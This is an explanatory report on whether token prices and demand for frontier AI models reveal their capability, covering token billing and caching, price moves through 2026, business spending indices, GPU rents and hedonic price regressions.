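# Can token prices and demand reveal frontier model capability?

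## How AI models are sold by the token, and what a capability signal would be

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a great deal of text to write answers, code and documents on request. Frontier models are the most capable ones at any given time, and the companies that train them include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies sell subscriptions to chat applications such as ChatGPT. They also sell metered access to the same models through an application programming interface (API), which lets another firm's software send requests to a model over the internet and receive its answers. The seller charges for the amount of text sent and received. Sellers post these prices publicly, and one large marketplace publishes how much text each model handles.

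Economists have long used prices and sales to infer the quality of cars and computers. The same method could be applied to token prices and sales. If buyers pay more for better models, or switch to them when prices are equal, an outsider could learn which models are more capable, and perhaps by how much, without running any tests. Whether this works depends on what goes into a token price.

### Tokens and the four parts of a bill

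Models read and write text in tokens, units about as long as a short word or part of one. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives a rough rule of four characters, or three quarters of an English word, per token. Different models divide text differently, and sellers generally charge by their own model's count, according to *Benchmarking Methodology* by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models and tracks their prices. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 4.7 and later models may turn the same text into up to 35% more tokens than earlier ones did. A customer who moved to one of them at the same list price (the publicly posted price before any discount) could pay up to 35% more to have the same document read.

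Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, divide a bill into four types of token. Input tokens are whatever the customer sends: instructions, documents and the conversation so far. Output tokens are the answer. Reasoning tokens are the working that many current models write out before they answer, often without showing it to the customer. Cache reads are input that the seller has already processed and stored, such as a long manual attached to every request. Output costs more than input because the model produces it one token at a time but processes a prompt in a single pass. Cache reads cost least because the seller skips most of the processing. Anthropic and OpenAI don't list a separate price for reasoning tokens and bill them as output.

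Suppose a programmer asks Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, to fix a bug in a large program. The request contains 100,000 tokens of code and conversation, 80,000 of which are already cached. The model writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning and a 1,000-token answer. At the list prices on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, the bill is as follows.

| Part of the bill | Tokens | Price per million | Charge |
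|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 20,000 | $8.00 | $0.160 |
| Cache reads | 80,000 | $0.20 | $0.016 |
| Reasoning | 4,000 | $40.00 | $0.160 |
| Visible answer | 1,000 | $40.00 | $0.040 |
| Total | 105,000 | | $0.376 |

The part that the programmer actually reads makes up about a tenth of the charge. Without the cache the same request would cost $1.00. (The sum leaves out the fee for putting text into the cache to begin with, which on Claude models is usually 1.25 times the input price for five minutes' storage and twice the input price for an hour's.)

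Two models with the same price per token can produce very different bills. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Running Artificial Analysis's full set of tests cost $5,324 on Astra and $13,129 on Fable, according to figures reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). OpenAI also notes that asking a model for more reasoning effort doesn't change its price per token but can change the number of tokens it uses, and so the total bill.

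### Blended prices and list prices

To compare models by a single price, analysts compute a blended price, a weighted average of the separate rates. The usual weights are three parts input to one part output, which gives Fable 5.2 a blended price of (3 × $8 + $40) / 4, or $16 per million tokens. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how fast token prices have fallen, uses these weights, as did an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis handbook. Artificial Analysis has since switched to seven parts cache reads, two parts input and one part output, which gives the same model a blended price of (7 × $0.20 + 2 × $8 + $40) / 10, or $5.74. The programmer's request above averages $3.58 per million tokens.

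None of these figures is wrong, but a blended price is hard to interpret without its weights, and a series that changes weights halfway can show a fall in price that no customer received. Real requests also have a higher ratio of input to output than three to one. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that the average request on OpenRouter, a marketplace that publishes its usage data, had grown to more than 6,000 input tokens and about 400 output tokens.

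The transaction price is what buyers pay per token after discounts, caching and their choice of model, and outsiders rarely see it. A single model often has several list prices. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list puts a million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra at $20, $40, $80 or $120, depending mostly on how quickly the customer wants them. Anthropic halves its prices for requests that can wait, and negotiates discounts for large customers case by case. Zhu points out that negotiated discounts are missing from the public record, so if they have grown, transaction prices have fallen faster than list prices without outsiders being able to tell.

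### Who sells

Developers sell their own models directly, and the large cloud platforms (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud) sell many of the same models. A closed model is one that only its developer and licensed partners may sell. Demirer and colleagues found that different sellers of the same closed model charge almost identical prices, probably because their contracts require it. For example, CloudPrice's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists the model on Amazon at $10 and $50, the same as OpenAI's own prices, and has a second listing that is 10% more expensive.

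Developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, publish the model's parameters, so any firm with suitable hardware can download them and sell access. Together AI, Groq and Cerebras specialize in this. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 firms running models for customers on OpenRouter in November 2024 and 90 in December 2025, when 14 open-weight models each had at least ten sellers. A host of an open-weight model has to set its price against others selling the same model, while the developer of a closed model competes only with different models.

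Marketplaces connect buyers with all of these sellers. OpenRouter gives customers access to hundreds of models through one account. It passes on each seller's own price and charges a 5.5% fee when customers buy credit. Vercel advertises a similar service on its *GPT-6 Astra* page. OpenRouter matters most here because, unlike the developers, it publishes both prices and token counts by model. Most outside research on demand relies on its data, although its customers are disproportionately start-ups and app developers.

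### Capability scores and why they need a check

Capability means how well a model performs tasks, whatever it costs. It is usually measured with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a marking scheme. A capability score combines many benchmarks into one number per model. The best known is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version averages nine benchmarks in four equally weighted groups: knowledge work, coding, science and general. One benchmark has 66 command-line tasks, each marked pass or fail, and another has 3,000 factual questions and deducts marks for guessing. Zhu instead estimates capability statistically from 4,605 scores that 782 models obtained on 64 benchmarks, accounting for how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones.

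A benchmark stops being useful for comparing the leading models once they get nearly everything right. The education company DeepLearning.AI reported in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* that version 4.0 of the Index dropped three widely used tests that the top models had largely mastered. Replacing tests keeps the Index informative, but it means that scores from different versions aren't directly comparable. Willison recorded a score of 61 for GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, and in late October the model scored 53. The most likely explanation is a new version of the Index, since the model had presumably not got worse.

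Test questions also leak into the text used to train later models, so a high score may partly reflect memory. Zhu found signs consistent with this in six of the nine long-running benchmarks where a check was possible. Many scores also come from the developers, who have a stake in the results. In Zhu's data, they reported 26% of all scores and 40% of those on the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2 is a typical case, with a table comparing the new model with its rivals on more than a dozen tests. The table includes a test of business workflows on which Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beats Fable. But Anthropic chose the tests, ran at least one of them itself, and notes that on one cybersecurity test each company's score comes from a different set of tasks.

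Demirer and colleagues caution that a gain from 20 to 21 on the Index may differ in difficulty or usefulness from a gain from 60 to 61. Prices, by contrast, are in dollars, which are the same unit at every price level. Buyers also try models on their own work, with problems that no developer has seen and results that nobody publishes. If those private trials affect what buyers pay or how much they use, market data would contain information about capability that public tests miss.

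### Cost and markup

Any price can be split into what the product costs to provide and how far the seller goes above or below that. For a token, the relevant cost is the serving cost, the computing cost of running an already trained model for one more request. The markup is the ratio of price to serving cost. Price is then serving cost times markup, or in logarithms:

log price = log serving cost + log markup

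A model's token price is, by definition, its running cost per token multiplied by a markup. Suppose one model sells for $16 per million tokens and another for $4. The more expensive one may cost four times as much to run, have four times the markup, or have twice the running cost and twice the markup. The prices alone are not enough to determine which.

Capability can raise a token's price through either the serving cost or the markup. Larger models do more arithmetic per token and have often been more capable, and buyers may pay extra for work that other models cannot do. But serving cost also depends on chips, electricity, software and how fully the seller keeps its machines busy, and the markup also depends on reputation, privacy guarantees, contracts and the seller's plans for the market.

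The textbook rule for the markup shows where capability might come in. Suppose a seller has one product and wants the most profit today. Profit is (*p* − *c*) × *q*, where *p* is the price, *c* the serving cost and *q* the quantity sold, which falls as the price rises. At the best price, a slightly higher one would gain exactly as much on the remaining sales as it lost on the departing ones. Solving for that point gives

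price = cost × *e* / (*e* − 1)

where *e* is the size of the price elasticity, the percentage by which usage falls when the price rises by one per cent. If *e* is 5, buyers leave readily and the seller charges 1.25 times cost. If *e* is 2, it charges twice cost. (If *e* is 1 or less the rule gives no price at all, since raising the price always pays.)

When a model can do something no rival can, its customers have no alternative, so *e* is low and the markup is high. When a rival catches up, *e* rises and the markup falls, though the first model is as capable as before. So even where the rule holds, the markup depends on a model's lead over the alternatives rather than on its capability.

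The rule also does not hold exactly. Anthropic can profitably charge more for Fable than the rule implies, because some of the customers it loses at the higher price will switch to its cheaper Opus. A company that wants market share will charge less. Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (1995) extended the logic to many competing products in a study of the car industry: buyers' tastes determine the elasticities, and these together with costs determine prices. Robert Feenstra's *Exact Hedonic Price Indexes* shows that when prices exceed the cost of one more unit, a regression of price on product characteristics that leaves out the markup distorts the estimated value of every characteristic.

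### Three tests for a useful signal

For prices or usage to serve as an outside check on capability scores, they would have to meet three conditions.

1. The signal must not be built from the benchmark scores that it is meant to check.
2. It must track capability when serving cost and the seller's strategy are held fixed.
3. It must add something that benchmarks lack.

A regression of price on Index scores can show that the two agree, but it cannot provide independent evidence that the Index is accurate, because the Index is one of its inputs. Raw prices and token counts do not use the Index as an input, but they are not fully independent of benchmark scores, because buyers also read leaderboards and may choose a model for its high score, which adds to its usage.

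Google's pricing of Gemini 4 Argon shows why cost and strategy need to be held fixed when using price to judge capability. Google launched the model in October 2026 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and announced then that both prices would double on 1 December. The model was not due to change that day, and presumably neither was the cost of running it, so anyone inferring capability from price would have wrongly concluded that Argon had improved.

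Market data are useful as a capability signal only if they add information that benchmarks lack, and a price that disagrees with a benchmark score does not necessarily do so. In late October 2026, by Willison's account, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the Index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53, yet Fable cost two and a half times as much per token. Anthropic set both prices. Fable may have been better at long, difficult jobs that the Index measures poorly, in which case its price reflected a capability that the score missed. It may instead have been more expensive to run, or an older model that Anthropic had not yet repriced (its successor arrived in November, 20% cheaper). All three explanations fit the two prices equally well, and choosing among them requires evidence on costs, demand and how the models perform at work outside the benchmarks.

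## How token prices moved from 2023 to December 2026

Token prices fell steeply between the middle of 2023 and early 2024, then hardly changed for almost two years. Demirer and colleagues reconstructed prices for this period from OpenRouter's model pages, using their own saved copies and the Internet Archive's. For each date they plotted the price of every paid model, without adjusting for quality or usage. After early 2024 the distribution of prices stayed roughly the same, even as developers released hundreds of newer models. At any given time, the most expensive tenth of models cost 50 to 150 times as much as the cheapest tenth.

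Part of the early fall may have come from cheap new models rather than price cuts. Each model counts once in the plot, so adding many cheap models shifts the distribution down even if no seller changes a price, and open-weight models multiplied in those same months. The price data also have gaps before November 2024.

Sellers of closed models rarely changed a price after launch. In an average week, the price changed on 1.8% of closed-model listings, against 5.5% for open-weight models. Weighted by usage, the figures were 0.9% and 10.5%. New versions often launched at the old version's price, as Claude 4 Sonnet did after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the list price did not reflect any improvement. Exceptions highlighted by YipitData, a market research firm, include OpenAI's halving of GPT-4o's input price in August 2024 and Anthropic's 67% reduction with Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

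The average price of tokens bought through OpenRouter was also fairly steady through 2025, at about $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens. These estimates are higher than what customers actually paid, because Demirer and colleagues could not see which tokens had been read from a cache.

### List prices in 2026

In 2026 prices rose at first. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in late April at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice the price of GPT-5.4. In May, according to *The Unsustainable Subsidy* by the investor Tunguz (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cost $5 and $25, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $2 and $12. In June Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5 at $10 and $50, twice the price of Opus.

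The cuts began on 30 July. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) sets out an 80% cut to GPT-5.6 Luna, the small model in the family, and a 20% cut to the mid-sized Terra, which now cost $2 and $12. The price of Sol, the largest, stayed the same. Axios noted in *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* that these cuts came three weeks after launch, while cuts often come months after.

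The table lists the main models' prices through the year, in dollars per million tokens. The prices up to September come mostly from a timeline in Woolf (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, and the November prices come from Willison and Anthropic's page.

| Date | Model | Input | Cache read | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late April | GPT-5.5 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $30.00 |
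| June | Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $0.50 | $30.00 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 | $0.10 | $6.00 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, new price | $0.20 | $0.02 | $1.20 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, three-month offer | $4.00 | $0.40 | $20.00 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10.00 | $0.25 | $50.00 |
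| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |

Despite all the cuts, the top of the range is still dearer than it was in the spring. OpenAI's flagship cost $2.50 per million input tokens before GPT-5.5 and costs $8 now. Anthropic's went from $5 to $8. The bottom of the range, meanwhile, fell to a tenth of its June price. By 10 November GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Meta's Muse Ember all cost $0.10 and $0.50, and Fable 5.2 cost 80 times as much. (Even these identical prices hold only for shorter prompts. Haiku's input price rises fivefold above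 100,000 tokens, while Luna's doubles above 272,000.)

The last week of September is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that price tracks capability. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol on September 22 at half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Woolf calls the new model a dud. A week later, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which Woolf found comparable to Astra in personal use. GPT-6.1 Sol had the same input and output prices as GPT-6 Sol, a fifth of Astra's. Woolf's view of the two models is one user's opinion, but if it is even roughly right, capability jumped within a week and the headline price did not change.

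Google, by contrast, scheduled a price increase for 1 December that would double the prices of both Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon to $4 and $20, the same as Opus 5.5.

Some price cuts were smaller than they looked. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June at $2 and $10, a third less than Sonnet 4.6. The price was a temporary offer at first and became permanent in August. But Sonnet 5 counts tokens by the newer method introduced with Opus 4.7. Willison compared the two Sonnet models on several documents and found that Sonnet 5 counted 1.42 times as many tokens in an English text, about 1.28 times as many in a Python program and practically the same number in a Chinese text. So a customer sending the English document paid only about 5% less, while one sending the Chinese document paid a third less.

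### Why a bill can fall while the input price stands still

For many customers, the cache-read price has the largest effect on the bill, even though it is the smallest number in each row. A coding agent works through a task in many steps, and at each step it sends the whole conversation so far back to the model. Nearly all of that text is already in the seller's cache, so the customer pays the cache-read rate for it each time.

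Willison published token counts from a day of using Fable 5 in June: 57.6 million cache reads, about 770,000 cache writes, 64,000 other input tokens and 301,000 output tokens. The table shows what those tokens would cost at each Fable version's rates, assuming that a cache write costs 1.25 times the input price.

| Part of the bill | Tokens (millions) | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
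| Cache reads | 57.60 | $57.60 | $14.40 | $11.52 |
| Cache writes | 0.77 | $9.62 | $9.62 | $7.69 |
| Other input | 0.06 | $0.64 | $0.64 | $0.52 |
| Output | 0.30 | $15.05 | $15.05 | $12.04 |
| Total | 58.73 | $82.91 | $39.71 | $31.76 |

The first total is within a couple of cents of the one Willison's tracking software showed. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the bill fell by 52% while the input and output prices stayed at $10 and $50, so tracking only those two prices would have missed the drop.

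Woolf estimates a larger saving of 70 to 75%, reasoning that cache reads make up 96 to 99% of what coding agents spend. That seems to confuse tokens with dollars. In Willison's log, cache reads are 98% of the tokens but only 69% of the cost, because each output token costs 50 times as much as a cache read. However, the log covers only one person's day, so it is weak evidence for the typical saving, and a newer model may use a different number of tokens for the same work.

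OpenAI also cut its cache-read prices more than its other prices. GPT-6.1 Sol's cache reads cost half as much as GPT-6 Sol's, with input and output prices unchanged. GPT-6.2 Astra's cache reads cost 60% less than GPT-6 Astra's, while its other prices fell 20%.

Caching also explains why customers' average price per token is so far below the list price. Willison's tokens on Fable 5, for example, work out at $1.41 per million.

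### What users paid when GPT-5.5 doubled the price

GPT-5.5's list prices per token were exactly twice GPT-5.4's, but list prices alone do not determine what customers pay. *GPT-5.5 Price Increase* (Summerville, 2026) used OpenRouter's request logs to measure the change for users who had sent most of their requests to GPT-5.4 and then made GPT-5.5 their main model. It compared their bills on 21 to 23 April, just before the launch, with those on 25 to 28 April. It excluded images, audio and cancelled requests, and grouped the remaining requests by prompt length. Token counts were comparable because the two models divide text into tokens in the same way.

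| Prompt length (tokens) | Change in median answer length | Change in cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | +7% | +92% |
| 2,000 to 10,000 | +52% | +69% |
| 10,000 to 25,000 | −32% | +51% |
| 25,000 to 50,000 | −19% | +62% |
| 50,000 to 128,000 | −28% | +49% |
| Over 128,000 | −34% | +85% |

Costs rose by 49 to 92%, depending on the group. Summerville says they didn't double because GPT-5.5 gives shorter answers to long prompts. That can't fully explain it, because answers to prompts of 2,000 to 10,000 tokens got 50% longer. This should have more than doubled the cost of those prompts, but it rose by 69%.

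For long prompts, answers are too small a part of the bill to matter much. At the average GPT-5.4 rate for its group, a request with a 50,000-token prompt cost about 3.7 cents, of which the median answer of 188 tokens accounted for less than 0.3 cents. Cutting the answer by 28% could reduce a 100% increase to about 96%, still far above 49%. Average answers may be much longer than median ones, so this arithmetic isn't conclusive. More likely, the switchers paid the cache-read rate on more of their input after the change, but Summerville does not report cache use.

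The two periods also differ in a way unrelated to the models, since the first ran from Tuesday to Thursday and the second included a weekend. Everyone in the sample had decided that GPT-5.5 was worth using at the higher price. The study therefore gives a fair idea of how much the doubling in price raised the cost per token for people who accepted it. It can't show how the doubling changed the cost of finishing a task, which would also depend on how many steps the new model needed.

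### Prices that businesses paid

No public series covers every token sale. Several firms publish average prices for the sales they can observe, and these averages fell a long way in the second half of 2026.

Ramp runs corporate cards and expense software, so it can see what its customers spend with OpenAI and Anthropic. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that the effective price fell 41%, from $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68 in early September. Using the same data, *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that since 1 August OpenAI's average price had dropped 38% to $0.48 and Anthropic's had dropped 22% to $0.90. In November, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reported that the average had fallen another 21% in a month.

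The exact price levels are less certain than the direction. By October, Ramp's figure for the peak had changed to $1.22 in late February, according to *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026), perhaps because Ramp revises its data as more transactions come in. A guide on Ramp's website gives an average of $0.72 for April, which would mean that nearly all of the fall from March to September happened within a month, but that figure probably comes from a different sample or method.

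That guide's prices by model are still useful. In April, by Ramp's figures, businesses paid an average of $1.42 per million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, $0.07 for its GPT-5-nano and $1.00 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5's list prices average $11.25 at the usual three-to-one weights, so businesses paid about an eighth of the blended list price. They paid $2.31 for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, probably because its users cached less or asked for more output. Ranking models by the price paid would therefore put GPT-4o above GPT-5.5.

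The analytics company Silicon Data covers a wider market with its *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, a daily blended rate across both frontier developers and open-weight sellers. The index more than doubled between December 2025 and its peak in May, according to 叶's *Token烧不动了*. Phillips gives the peak as $2.07 per million tokens in late May and puts the index below $1 in October. It was $0.89 in early November, according to 中财网's *LLM支出指数周降7% 成本拐点显现 AI算力需求持续攀升* (2026). The index rises when customers move to expensive models and falls when they move to cheap ones, even if no seller changes its prices. OpenRouter's customers, who are quicker to look for lower prices, paid about 15% less per token at the end of March than at the start of the year, YipitData estimates.

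Vercel, which routes requests to many developers' models, has measured the effect of this switching. The average price per token on its service rose almost 20% in May, held steady in June and fell 13.6% in July. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) recalculates the July average as if customers had kept June's mix of models, and the fall disappears. A quarter of customers cut their cost per token by more than 30%, and another quarter paid at least 20% more. In the Vercel data that Woolf reproduces, the October average was 43.3% of its April level, which also reflects the price cuts of late summer.

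Vercel values every request at the list price, so its figure reflects which models customers choose but not the discounts they negotiate. Ramp's figure is based on what businesses spent, so it should include those discounts, but it covers only Ramp's customers and two developers.

How an index weights its models can matter more than any of this. On 22 October, when Silicon Data's index was below $1, The Grid's *Basket Unit Cost* (2026) put the price of a basket of models on OpenRouter at $5.11 per million tokens. It assumes three parts input to one part output and weights each model by the money spent on it. The same page reports $32.0 million of spending on 28.1 trillion tokens a day, which is $1.14 per million. Both figures can be right because the second is an average over tokens, not spending. If 90 million tokens sell at $0.10 per million and 10 million sell at $10, the average price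 is $1.09 weighted by tokens and about $9.18 weighted by spending.

### Token prices and GPU rents

Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that tokens became cheaper during 2026 while the chips that run the models became more expensive to rent. The gap was still widening in November, when the average token price fell 39%, GPU rents rose, and total spending rose 8%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026).

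Phillips concludes that the industry's costs already exceed what it can charge and that the gap is growing. The two series can't establish that. A GPU rents by the hour, and the cost of a token depends on how many tokens the chip produces in that hour:

cost per token = rent per hour / tokens per hour

If rent rises by 20% and better software doubles the output, the cost of a token falls by 40%. Rents don't measure that gain in output. Cache reads and small models, which take less computing, also now make up more of the total tokens.

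Chip rents, like token prices, have both a list price and a transaction price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an hour on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, cost $2.74 on an index of actual deals, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. Comparing advertised rents with the token prices customers pay would therefore make token sellers' margins look smaller than they are. Rents for different chips can also move in different directions. 中财网 reported that in the first week of November, rents for the H100 and the newer H200 edged up while the rent for the even newer B200 fell 2%.

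Developers also rent GPUs to train new models, so rising rents may come from the race to build the next model rather than from demand for current ones. Rents measure how scarce computing is, and a model could become much more capable or much less popular without visibly affecting them.

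## Hedonic regressions: what price differences between models say

Average prices and chip rents describe the market as a whole. To find out whether more expensive models are better, an outsider has to compare models on sale at the same time. Economists usually do this with a hedonic regression, which relates a product's price to its measured characteristics. *Hedonic Prices and Quality Adjusted Price Indices Powered by AI* (Bajari, Cen and colleagues, 2021) traces the method to Court in 1939 and Griliches in 1961, who treated a product's price as the market value of its features. For a car, for example, the regression estimates how much of the price comes from its weight and how much from its horsepower.

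The simplest hedonic regression for token prices uses a graph with each model's capability score on the horizontal axis and the logarithm of its price on the vertical axis, and finds the straight line that passes closest to the points. The slope of the line, called the price gradient, is how much the log of price rises with one more unit of measured capability. A slope of 0.04 means that each extra point goes with a price about 4% higher. R² is the share of the variation in log prices that the line accounts for. It is 1 if every model sits on the line and 0 if the score doesn't help predict price. With several characteristics, the regression estimates a slope for each one while holding the others fixed.

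### Why the slope is not what buyers would pay

Sherwin Rosen supplied the theory in *Hedonic Prices and Implicit Markets* (1974). In a competitive market with many varieties, each level of quality has a going price, and together these prices form a schedule. Each buyer picks the variety at which a little more quality would cost exactly as much as it is worth to them. Sellers choose what quality to offer by comparing the extra price they would get for a little more quality with the extra cost of providing it. The schedule consists of the prices at which buyers' and sellers' choices match, and different buyers choose different points on it.

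Suppose a model that scores 30 costs $1 and a model that scores 60 costs $8. A translation company stays with the cheap model because better translations aren't worth another $7 to it. A software company buys the better model and would have paid $30 for it. An outsider who sees the prices and purchases learns that the gain is worth at least $7 to the software company and at most $7 to the translation company, but not how much either would pay for it. Token buyers do differ in this way. Demirer and colleagues found that on OpenRouter in late 2025, the models used for programming averaged 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and those used for translation averaged 32.

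Rosen assumed that no seller could set its own price. Ariel Pakes dropped that assumption in *A Reconsideration of Hedonic Price Indexes with an Application to PC's* (2003). When sellers have market power, price is cost plus a markup, and the markup depends on buyers' tastes and on which rival products exist. Since log price is log serving cost plus log markup, the slope splits in the same way:

slope of log price = slope of log serving cost + slope of log markup

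A slope of 0.039 could come entirely from serving cost or entirely from markups. Cost could also rise by 6% a point while markups shrink by 2%, because the best models face the toughest competition. Pakes concluded that the coefficients need not stay the same over time, or even have the expected sign. Buyers may want a feature even if its coefficient is negative.

### Five regressions on 152 models

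Demirer and colleagues ran the best-known regressions of this kind on token prices. They used list prices for input tokens from OpenRouter in late 2025 and scores from the Index, which then combined eight benchmarks. Scores were available for about half of OpenRouter's models, and those models handled 87% of its tokens. The regressions cover 152 models, weighted equally regardless of usage.

The table gives the five versions, each adding to the one before. The numbers are changes in log price, with standard errors in brackets. Context length is the amount of text a model can take in at once.

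| | Score only | Plus model features | Plus model age | Plus developer | Plus slope varying with age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more Index point | 0.039 (0.009) | 0.029 (0.010) | 0.040 (0.011) | 0.052 (0.014) | 0.047 (0.017) |
| Open-weight | | −2.46 (0.27) | −2.17 (0.27) | −2.00 (0.46) | −1.91 (0.44) |
| Supports reasoning | | −0.11 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.32) | −0.15 (0.37) | 0.10 (0.37) |
| Log context length | | −0.35 (0.13) | −0.26 (0.13) | −0.27 (0.15) | −0.32 (0.15) |
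| Extra slope if over 360 days old | | | | | 0.085 (0.025) |
| R² | 0.101 | 0.420 | 0.457 | 0.587 | 0.615 |

When the score is the only explanatory variable, each additional point is associated with a 3.9% higher price (about 2% to 6%, given the standard error). So better models tend to cost more, but the score accounts for only 10% of the variation in prices. At almost any score, the most expensive models cost up to 100 times as much as the cheapest.

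Hedonic regressions can explain much more of the variation in prices than this. Bajari and colleagues explained 80 to 90% of it for clothes on Amazon, including clothes they had kept out of the fitting. They had much more information about each product, because they turned each garment's photographs and description into about 2,000 numbers, while the regression on the Index uses one number per model. But even with every control added, the token regression explains only 61.5% of the variation, measured on the same models that Demirer and colleagues used to fit it.

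Adding the model features raises R² to 42%. Nearly all of the gain probably comes from whether a model is open-weight, since that coefficient is about nine times its standard error.

The coefficient on reasoning changes sign from one version of the regression to the next and is never distinguishable from zero. By contrast, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that reasoning models cost an average of 31.5 times as much as others. That figure averages four quarterly ratios ranging from 0.5 to 83, and the comparison does not hold capability fixed. The ratio of 83 comes from comparing a $15 reasoning model with a typical price of $0.18 for the rest. The regression compares models with equal scores, so if reasoning raises a model's score, the coefficient on the score captures the resulting effect on price.

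Du also argues that the premium came from market power rather than cost, citing DeepSeek's launch of its reasoning model R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens, 96% below OpenAI's o1. If DeepSeek was covering its costs at that price, reasoning need not be expensive to run. But o1 may have been a much larger model, so we can't infer from R1's price what o1 cost OpenAI.

Context length is a real example of Pakes's warning. Doubling it goes with a price 16 to 21% lower, depending on the version. Developers have put long context windows into cheap, fast models, and the coefficient picks up whatever else makes those models cheap. The price is presumably not lower because buyers dislike being able to send longer documents.

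Adding model age raises R² by less than four points, and giving each developer its own base price raises it by 13 more. The slope on the score then rises to 0.052, so among models from the same developer, a score one point higher goes with a price about 5% higher. When Demirer and colleagues let the slope vary with age, it was about 5% per point for new models and 14% for models more than 360 days old. Sellers of closed models rarely change prices after launch, so the steep slope among old models probably reflects the price of capability when those models came out.

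The blog post *Tokens Aren't Fungible* (whoisnnamdi, 2026) concludes from the table that brand explains more of the price than capability does, since developer identity adds 13 points of R² and the score alone explains 10. This comparison is unfair to the score, which is a single variable, whereas developer identity is one variable per developer. Each added variable raises R² a little by chance. If the 152 models came from 20 developers, chance alone would add about 7 of the 13 points. The order also matters, because developer identity enters the regression last, so its 13 points include only price variation that the score and the other controls leave unexplained.

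### Open-weight models at equal scores

The most widely quoted result comes from the coefficient of −2.00 on open-weight models. Since 1 − exp(−2.00) is 0.865, an open-weight model costs about 87% less than a closed model with the same score, context length, age and developer. If the closed model costs $2.00 per million tokens, the open-weight one costs about $0.27. The other versions of the regression give between 85% and 91%, consistent with the 90% in the working paper's abstract. The standard error of 0.46 gives a 95% confidence interval of 67% to 94%.

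A newer version of the study appeared in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in the summer of 2026. Its abstract, which Taylor (2026) reproduces in *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*, gives a gap of about 90%, so there is no sign that the gap had closed.

Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations. The Index may not measure something that closed models do better, or buyers may value open-weight models less for reasons such as weaker brands, privacy concerns and less customer support. Both explanations are consistent with their finding that open-weight models still handle well under half of OpenRouter's tokens.

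A third possibility is that the gap partly reflects closed models' markups. Hosts of the same open-weight model undercut one another until the price is close to serving cost, while the developer of a closed model can keep a markup. The gap could then exist even if buyers valued open-weight models as highly as closed ones.

The version with developer identity gives some support to this. Its estimate of −2.00 comes entirely from developers with both closed and open-weight models, since only they allow a comparison within one company. OpenAI, for example, sells closed models such as GPT-5, while outside hosts sell access to the open-weight models it released in the summer of 2025. The gap is nearly as wide within these companies as in the whole sample, so the developer's reputation is unlikely to explain most of it. But there are probably only a few such companies, which is why the standard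 error is so large, and their open-weight models may also be cheaper to run.

### What a doubled price says about capability

An outsider who wants to use price as a signal has to estimate capability from price, whereas the regression estimates price from capability. For example, the outsider may want to know how much better to expect a model to be if it costs twice as much as another.

Running the regression backwards would give an estimate of capability from price. Each point adds 0.039 to the logarithm of price, and the logarithm of 2 is 0.693, so a doubled price would imply a score 0.693 / 0.039, or about 18 points, higher. That is about two thirds of the gap in December 2025 between the model that produced the median token on OpenRouter, which scored 44, and the best available model, which scored a little over 70.

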